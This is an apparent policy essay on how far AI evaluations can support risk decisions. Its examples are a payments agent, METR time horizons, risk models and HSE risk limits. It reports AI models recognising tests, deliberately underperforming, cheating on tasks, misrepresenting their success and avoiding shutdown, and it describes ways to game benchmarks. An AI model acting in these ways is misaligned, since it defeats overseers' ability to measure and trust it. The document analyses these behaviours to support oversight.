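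Ordinary benchmarks are harder still to interpret, because their units have no meaning outside the test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. If that is right, a memo can cite a test to support the claim that a new model is more capable, but claiming that it is twice as capable requires a further argument about what a point on the scale represents.

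### Tests and real work

*Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025) describes four types of evaluation that evaluators at RAND use, from least to most realistic: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and experiments that compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. Each type requires more money, time and expertise than the one before it.

METR's tasks are high on this ladder, but METR describes them as "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear criterion of success, and they don't require dealing with colleagues or remembering earlier meetings. The agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

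Evidence from autumn 2026 supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

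Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap. At a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably overstate how misleading the tests are, because the extrapolation and the companies' choice of different, messier tasks may each explain part of the difference. But even a gap a tenth as large would matter to someone planning to replace staff.

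The department could run a more realistic test fairly cheaply by giving the agent last month's claims, with its power to release money switched off, and comparing its decisions with the staff's.

### Leaked questions

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that newer models have often seen the results of older tests, or even the full set of questions and answers. Even without a leak, developers can teach to the test by training on similar material.

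A little training on similar tasks may be enough to shift a result. *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for that year's leading models. Getting one or two more of them right would have significantly lengthened a model's measured time horizon. The post suggests that a developer could achieve this by training on similar problems in cybersecurity and machine learning, but it does not show that any developer did.

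Hong found that the two models with the highest scores failed at ordinary work. One would expect this if developers had trained for the benchmarks, but also if ordinary work is harder than the benchmarks, so the result can't settle which explanation is right.

Evaluators protect their tests by keeping the questions private. METR, for instance, will run its private tasks on an open-source model only through a provider that retains none of the data. Manheim points out that the public and policymakers cannot inspect a secret test. This drawback is easy to accept for the payments agent, because the department can write its own dummy invoices, show them to an auditor, and keep them from the vendor until the test is over.

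### Tests that models outgrow

Researchers call a test saturated once all systems pass nearly everything on it. The test then no longer distinguishes between systems, and it no longer provides reassurance, because there are too few failures to suggest a limit on what they can do. A model that usually fails at two-hour tasks is unlikely to manage two-week ones, so a hard test can indicate a rough practical limit even though it can't prove one.

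According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. That month, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval is so wide because a model that passes almost every task leaves few failures from which to estimate that length. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

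Changing the tasks in an evaluation can also change the result, even when the models stay the same. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the shift to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new set.

Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare, since people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

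*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach 32 hours in less than a month, so those million-dollar tasks would soon be within the best models' horizon.

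Most of the remaining difficulty is in evaluating work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The grades are few and depend on expert opinion, so an official should treat "borderline above the bar" as the considered judgment of experts, which is weaker evidence than a measurement but much better than none.

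### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's audit often found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested. Such awareness is a worse problem for the memo than a shortage of runs. The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on how often the agent takes unauthorised actions in tests. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, neither 300 clean runs nor three million can bound how often it takes such actions outside tests.

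An evaluator can make the test harder to recognise, for example by replaying the department's real claims, or measure how much recognition matters. To measure this, testers could run the same claims twice, once unchanged and once with a line stating that this is an evaluation, and compare the rates. If the rates match, testers can be more confident that the result applies to real use, but not certain, since the agent may have recognised the test both times.

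### What has changed since 2024

Barnett and Thiergart warned that a system might recognise a test and behave better in it, or deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do. Much of this was still theoretical when they wrote, but models now routinely recognise tests. Models also cheat more, so the view that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability needs more care than it did then.

Barnett and Thiergart also held that no approach existed for measuring a system's tendencies, but researchers have since made progress. Researchers now count misconduct in thousands of real sessions with coding agents, and OpenAI checks its predictions about a new model against what happens after release. These methods measure common misbehaviour in ordinary conditions, but they don't cover the case that worried Barnett and Thiergart most, a system that behaves well until an unusual opportunity arises.

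Evaluators have also begun to look beyond outward behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked the company to complete a checklist about whether anything might make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such checks can make deliberate underperformance a less likely explanation for a failure. This weakens the claim that a failure shows nothing about ability, but only as far as the written reasoning is a fair record and the developer's answers are accurate.

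Forecasting has improved less. Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests on today's models cannot reliably predict which specific abilities later models will have. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The 27-hour figure in METR's November results comes from different tasks, so it is still hard to say how far off the prediction was.

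### Questions that tests settle today

The questions below all have answers that somebody has observed. Each answer holds for the models, tasks and dates in question.

- Can AI systems complete software projects that would take a skilled person several working days? Yes, about half the time, if the project is well specified and a program can check the result. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours.
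- Does a newer model speed up a given piece of AI research? On one task, yes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5 they needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The effect on a whole company's research is still an estimate: METR's figure for Anthropic is that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as about 1.3 to 3 times.
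- Can an organisation hand its work to a current model and get what it would accept from an employee? At Epoch AI, no: Hong found that none of six models met the standard. Because this is a failure, better tools could overturn it without any new model.
- How often do coding agents seriously misrepresent their success to the people using them? In Zhang's study of 8,600 real sessions, around 2% of the time. If the sessions were independent and the grading correct, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

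## From test results to an estimate of risk

The minister's memo goes from 300 clean runs to a "low" risk of serious harm in two sentences. Estimating that risk properly requires multiplying four numbers, and the 300 runs provide evidence about only one of them.

### The arithmetic behind "low"

An unauthorised payment does serious damage only if the department's checks miss it and the loss is large or hard to recover. The expected number of serious incidents in a year is therefore

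$$N \times p \times m \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of payments the agent handles, $p$ is the rate at which it takes unauthorised actions, $m$ is the share of those actions that the checks miss, and $s$ is the share of the missed ones that cause serious loss. At 10,000 payments a month, $N$ is 120,000. Suppose the checks miss 10% of unauthorised actions, and 1% of the missed ones cause serious loss.

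Suppose also that the memo's author took the agent's rate to be 1 in 100,000. That gives 1.2 unauthorised actions a year, 0.12 missed ones and 0.0012 serious incidents, so the chance of a serious incident is about 0.1% a year. Many people would call that low, but it is for the minister to decide whether it is tolerable.

But the rate of 1 in 100,000 did not come from the test. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 1%. At that rate, the same calculation gives 1,200 unauthorised actions, 120 missed ones and 1.2 serious incidents a year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is $1 - e^{-1.2}$, or about 70%.

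| Rate of unauthorised action | Chance that such an agent completes 300 clean runs | Serious incidents expected a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 0.0012 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1.2 | 70% |

To support a rate of 1 in 100,000 by testing alone, the department would need 300,000 clean runs, which is two and a half years of payments. The author may have had other grounds for the figure, such as the same agent's record in another department. If so, the memo should cite them, because "low" depends on them far more than on the 300 runs.

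It would also be wrong to tell the minister that the risk is 70%, because that figure assumes a rate of 1%, the highest that fits comfortably with the test. The best guess is lower, and how much lower depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who began with no idea of the rate, and treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, would now put the chance of a serious incident at about 28%. Someone who saw the same 300 runs but had already watched similar agents handle millions of payments would start from a much lower rate and end with a much lower risk.

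The department could measure the share of errors that its checks miss by mixing a few hundred dummy payments containing errors into the ones staff review and counting how many get through. The share of missed errors that cause serious loss is harder to measure. Records of past mistakes by staff would help, but an agent may make different mistakes. Multiplying averages also hides cases where both shares are high at once. A fraudster, for example, will look for payments that are large and easy to miss. If the checks miss half of these, and a tenth of the missed ones cause serious loss, each attempt that fools the agent carries 50 times the average risk.

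### Trials, risk models and expert elicitation

Officials often have to act before anyone can observe the missing numbers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested. They consider the science of AI too immature for the narrow standard of evidence-based policy in medicine, which often gives priority to randomised trials, and they also count modelling, simulation and historical cases as evidence.

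"Uplift" trials can still fill one important gap by measuring how much a model helps people do something. METR's pilot, for example, found a 1.8-fold gain in speed on one AI research task. In an estimate of misuse risk, though, such a result changes only one factor in the chain.

A quantitative risk model is a way of setting out all the factors at once. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them for different kinds of cyberattack. Many of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk management. Each model resembles the payments calculation: it multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Because an attacker has to complete every step, such as getting into a network and then running malicious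 code there, the chance of success is itself a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the chance that the attacker completes a step, given that they have completed the one before. Errors compound when many terms are multiplied. If each of ten terms is 20% too high, the result is about six times the correct value.

Two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, connect these models to evaluations. A pilot published earlier the same year, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had already tried turning Cybench performance into probabilities. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could complete a given task. The experts' answers turn a measured benchmark score into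 an estimate of risk.

Murray and colleagues collected the answers with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. Between the two rounds, the experts met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

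The experts disagreed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI. Some experts seemed to recognize when their guesses were far from everyone else's and gave wider ranges, while others did not. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure.

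A computer then drew values at random from each expert's ranges, multiplied them and repeated the process many times. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its lower and upper limits and $m$ is now the most likely value. With a most likely value of 10 attackers and limits of 1 and 200, the mean is about 40. High upper limits can therefore raise the average a long way above what anyone thinks most likely. In the ransomware model, the average total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. An official who receives an "expected loss" from such a model should ask for the median as well.

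Running a Delphi study for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The imaginary experts also agreed with one another more than the real ones did, perhaps only because one model played all five.

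In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with little or no AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which seems the best use of such models for now. Two advisers who call a risk "high" and "low" can argue indefinitely. If they fill in the same model, they may discover that they differ only about how many criminal groups would switch to AI, which someone could investigate.

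### Evaluations and expert disagreement

Many officials hope that experts will agree once testers have run enough evaluations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an experiment that bears on this hope. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

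Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and met in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

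Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by about 5% on average, to about 21.5 points.

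The figure is small partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates that person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Somebody at 0.1% therefore cannot expect, with more than a 10% chance, to end up at 1% or higher. The institute illustrates a strong crux with a worried person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would bring the estimate down to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%:

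$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% \approx 25\%.$$

This person would probably become slightly more worried, but might become much less worried. The 5% is likewise an average over possible answers, and an alarming result from METR could have changed some sceptics' views a lot. The participants also considered the questions one at a time, so it is unclear how much several surprising answers together would have changed their views.

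Most of the remaining disagreement was about questions that no test before 2030 would settle. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the probability of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years at 40%, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics tended to discount until somebody demonstrated the danger.

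The result may exaggerate how stubborn experts are in general, because there were only 22 participants and the institute had picked them for their strong disagreement. Still, scholars who collaborate with rivals in this way seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses indicated some change of belief, 24% indicated none and 41% indicated that it was complicated.

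If two advisers disagree about how often the payments agent obeys hidden instructions, the dummy-invoice test should bring their estimates much closer. But a minister whose decision depends on the chance of catastrophe by 2100 should expect to decide while the experts still disagree about that chance. They may disagree less about what to do, though. One of the sceptics said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

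### The forecasting record

When an estimate cannot be checked in time, an official can at least ask how well the people who made it did on questions that now have answers. Forecasting panels exist partly to build such track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters underestimated it by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

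The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Participants forecast the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that AI would reach on METR's tests by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

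In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

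Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd attributes the low forecasts to assuming that progress would slow partway to its pre-2024 pace and to misreading the benchmark scale. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

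Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with results and finds most of them close. Forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the actual scores were 40.7% and 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. A risk model tied to Cybench would therefore have reached its more dangerous settings earlier than the forecasts implied.

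Forecasters' record of underestimating AI is a good reason to assume that next year's agent will be more capable than the experts say, but not to raise every estimate of AI risk. These forecasts are mostly about what AI can do, and harm also depends on who uses it, for what, and against which defences. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even while they were underestimating the technology. Greater capability could lead next year's agent to misdirect either more payments or fewer.

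A department could also ask an AI for its forecast, at little cost. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that chance could easily explain. Alexander (2026) warns in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI forecasters' success may not carry over to conditional questions, such as what happens if the minister approves the agent. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Their success also doesn't seem to extend to predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

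### Judging an estimate before the outcome is known

An estimate that gives each factor and its source is easier to judge than a bare "low", and it lets the reader see which factor matters most. For the payments agent, that is the rate of unauthorised action, which differs by a factor of 1,000 between the top and bottom rows of the table. Even if the department's checks caught nothing, the risk would rise only about tenfold. An adviser with money for one more study should therefore spend it on measuring that rate.

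It also helps if several people make their estimates separately before comparing them, and write down their reasons. Agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Murray and colleagues point out that all their experts might be far from the true value, and the same is true of any panel whose members have read the same few papers.

The exact wording of the question also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% probability to artificial general intelligence before 2100. This was a forecast about opinion, because the experts were estimating the chance that most of the panel would one day agree that it existed. The institute had earlier corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because of an error involving a similarly worded question.

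An estimate often has consequences that can be observed long before the outcome itself. If the agent's rate is 1 in 100,000, the department's checks should catch almost nothing in the first month, about 0.09 unauthorised actions on average. At 1 in 1,000 they should catch about nine, and at 1 in 100 about 90. Before deployment, the memo's author could write down these figures and the number of catches at which the department would switch the agent off. Staff could approve every payment by hand during that month, which would limit the damage if the assumed rate was wrong.

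## Deciding what risk is acceptable

Even if everyone in the department accepted the figure behind the memo's "low", a 0.1% chance of a serious incident in a year, the minister could not decide from that figure alone. The minister would also have to judge how bad an incident would be and how much would be lost by waiting, and people who agree on every probability can disagree about both.

### Two ministers and one probability

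Let $p$ be the chance of a serious incident in the coming year, $L$ the loss if one happens, and $C$ the cost of delaying the agent for that year. Deploying costs $pL$ on average and waiting costs $C$, so the simplest rule is to deploy when

$$pL < C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{C}{L}.$$

The tolerable probability is $C/L$, the cost of delay divided by the loss from a serious incident. Suppose a year's delay would cost £2 million, mostly in overtime for the staff who process claims. A minister who puts the loss at £500 million tolerates a probability of 0.4% and deploys, while one who puts it at £5 billion tolerates only 0.04% and waits.

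The two ministers agree on every fact, including that an incident would leave pensioners and small suppliers unpaid for several weeks, and that some people would fall behind on their rent and some businesses would close. The minister with the lower figure counts mainly the money the department would have to replace. The minister with the higher figure also counts the hardship heavily, along with people no longer trusting the state to pay them. An accountant could check how much money the department would have to replace, but not how heavily the hardship should count.

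The rule does show when more testing is worthwhile. If the probability turned out to be below 0.04%, both ministers would deploy, and if it was above 0.4%, both would wait. Anywhere in between, they would still disagree even with a better estimate. An adviser can also use the rule to work out how bad an incident would have to be to justify waiting. At a probability of 0.1%, deploying is cheaper on average unless an incident would be worse than losing £2 billion. The minister still has to judge whether it would be, but that is a much narrower question than "Is the risk acceptable?"

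Waiting has risks too, because staff who process claims by hand also make large mistakes. If their yearly chance of a serious incident is $q$, deploying is cheaper when $(p-q)L < C$. With $q$ at 0.07%, the agent adds only 0.03 percentage points, and both ministers deploy. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the agent is compared with. AI developers often report this kind of difference as marginal risk, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* they use different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A developer that compares its model with a competitor's equally dangerous model will find almost no marginal risk.

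### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. In the payments case, taxpayers save the £2 million, while the people who would go unpaid had no say. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, does consider who bears a risk and whether they had a say in it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, puts the public's yearly risk of death from gas at about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE still enforces the gas rules firmly, because some landlords skip cheap safety checks, which endangers their tenants, who are often young.

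Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on consent. HSE sets the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, but at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others expose them to the risk for the good of society. A calculation that gives every death the same monetary value cannot account for this tenfold difference.

Some losses are also permanent. Switching the agent off will not reopen the businesses that closed, whereas a minister who waits can still deploy it next year, perhaps knowing more. The rule ignores this difference, so it tends to make waiting look worse than it is.

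When the potential loss is enormous, nobody can check by observation whether a risk meets the rule. If an incident would cost £2 trillion, the tolerable probability is one in a million a year, which is far too small to observe, as with Weinberg's reactor accidents. The rule also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing £2 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of £2 million, though many people would gladly pay £2 million to eliminate that chance.

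HSE is similarly cautious about large accidents. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so an accident that kills 50 people would count as a loss of £50 million. If closing a chemical plant would cost £1 million a year, the cost-loss rule would allow up to a 2% chance of such an accident every year. But HSE considers anything above 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, intolerable. That limit is a hundred times stricter, and the rule would match it only if each death counted for £100 million. HSE does use higher values for risks that people particularly dread, though this gap is very large. Better estimates of the risk would not settle whether HSE is right to be this strict. A critic could argue that 50 deaths in one accident are no worse than 50 separate deaths, and that the money might save more lives on the roads.

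### Assessing a risk and managing it

After years of bitter disputes in the United States over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress ordered a study of whether to separate the analysis of health risks from rulemaking. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), defines risk assessment as using facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It defines risk management as weighing options and choosing an action, which also involves engineering, economics and politics.

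An assessment in this scheme has up to four steps. Scientists establish whether a chemical causes harm, how the chance of harm rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. They then describe the resulting risk and how uncertain it is. For the payments agent, the equivalent steps would establish whether it can misdirect money, how often it does so, how many payments it will handle, and how much damage is likely. The minister would then choose what to do.

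The National Research Council wanted agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities, but it advised against giving them to separate organisations, because that would delay answers without improving the data. It also recognised that assessments contain policy choices, such as which mathematical model to use when projecting from high doses to low ones, the choice Weinberg faced with the mice. It recommended that agencies make these choices in advance, in common guidelines, rather than separately for each product.

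Some practitioners separated risk assessment from risk management more strictly than the committee intended. Warner North, a committee member, later told a workshop that practice had arguably gone too far in this direction, according to a National Academies summary of his talk. He also complained that analysts were using simple methods, suitable for screening, to support major regulatory decisions. In later reports, the council brought decision-makers in at the start to settle which options an assessment should compare. The basic framework survived, and the National Academies' *Sustainability and the U.S. EPA* (2011) describes risk assessment as a key tool after 25 years of use.

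The minister has a practical reason to talk to the assessors early. If their only instruction is to "assess the agent", they may estimate the risk of full deployment and never look at a version in which a person must approve every payment above £500.

### Limits that a public body has published

Once assessors have produced a figure, somebody needs a line to compare it with. HSE has published several.

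| Risk | HSE's line |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public from an imposed risk | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of a worker or a member of the public | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE tolerates a risk that falls between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" if the activity has benefits and whoever creates the risk has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

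Anyone can look up where these numbers came from. The limit on accidents that kill 50 people comes from a judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger they posed, and ministers judged that the danger was just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on that decision. It defends the figure of one in a million by comparing it with people's overall risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. The comparison shows that the added risk is tiny, but someone still had to decide that it was acceptable.

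HSE describes the limits as guidelines, and they seldom decide a case because most industries are well within them. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. Public concern can also lead the government to regulate a small risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities. Few people had ever died on these activities, but a public consultation had supported the change. This could be an overreaction to a single accident, or a considered view that people who look after other people's children should meet a higher standard.

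Aviation has a published figure too. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* stresses that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Who draws the line for AI

Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, and they seldom express it as a probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how they rely on capability thresholds, which often leave out how many people would misuse a model and what defences they would meet. When a model crosses a threshold, some companies treat this as a reason not to release it, while others move to a stricter set of protections.

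Outsiders have had little part in setting these limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept, and scored it 0% for how it defines its risk tolerance. Some developers, including Anthropic, also weigh the benefits of release themselves.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is, as CSET notes, a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must determine whether a model's large-scale ("systemic") risks are acceptable, and may proceed only if they are. They write the criteria themselves, normally as measurable levels of capability, and add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. They also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification,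 the conditions that would invalidate it, and an account of whether outsiders influenced the decision. The code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so developers still make that value choice themselves, but they have to make it explicit, at least to the AI Office.

California's law, SB 53, also lets companies design their own risk management. A year after it passed, Singer and colleagues were still working through basic questions about how to apply it, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They call the law a critical first step and want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. California now has a better chance of finding out how much risk developers accept, but it has not set its own limit.

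*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after releasing them. Officials cited a possible way around the safeguards that could unlock abilities useful for cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. The government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions. Without a published standard, other developers could learn very little from the episode about what risk the government would accept next time.

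### Developers, regulators or legislatures

Developers know their models best, and they can revise a threshold in weeks when a change in the law might take years. But they don't bear all the harm from an accident. Suppose outsiders would suffer nine-tenths of the loss. Even an honest company that counts only its own share would put the loss at $L/10$, so its tolerable probability would be $10C/L$, ten times what it would be if it counted everyone's losses. Competition raises that probability further by increasing $C$, since customers may leave during a delay. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation push some of the loss back onto the company, but it can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it.

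Regulators can hold every company to the same standard and consult the people at risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* suggests that consistent criteria, as in aviation, would help outsiders understand developers' choices. But aviation regulators have decades of accident records, while an AI regulator would depend on the companies for much of its evidence. Regulators also have a narrow remit. HSE acknowledges that when it considers whether a railway operator should invest in safety, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the health service, because the government decides that. Domino and Weedon worry that treating risk as an objective property of models hides choices about which harms to count. Their criticism is mostly of companies, but a regulator staffed by engineers could make the same mistake.

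Legislatures can weigh one public need against another, such as trains against hospitals, and voters can remove their members. However, legislatures are slow and cannot sensibly rule on every model release. A law also usually needs a measurable trigger, such as the computing power used to train a model, but computing power may soon be a poor guide to risk. Bommasani and colleagues accept that such triggers are imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

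Most of these objections are to giving one body the whole job. With Canvey Island, ministers took responsibility for judging a particular risk tolerable, and specialists at HSE turned that judgment into a criterion for other sites. A similar division of work could suit AI. Companies already produce evidence and outsiders increasingly check it, but elected politicians have hardly begun to say how much risk they would tolerate.

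### Who has to prove what

Often there is no probability estimate that everyone accepts. The outcome then depends on the default, which may be to allow a system until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or to hold it back until somebody shows that it is safe.

Leaving a system unrestricted until harm is proven is also a value choice. By the cost-loss rule, a government should restrict a system when the probability of harm exceeds $C/L$, where $C$ is the cost of the restriction and $L$ is the loss from the harm. Someone who wants to be 95% sure of the harm before restricting anything is treating the restriction as almost as bad as the harm. That might be reasonable for a ban on a popular soap that may cause rashes, but it is much harder to defend if the harm is thousands of deaths.

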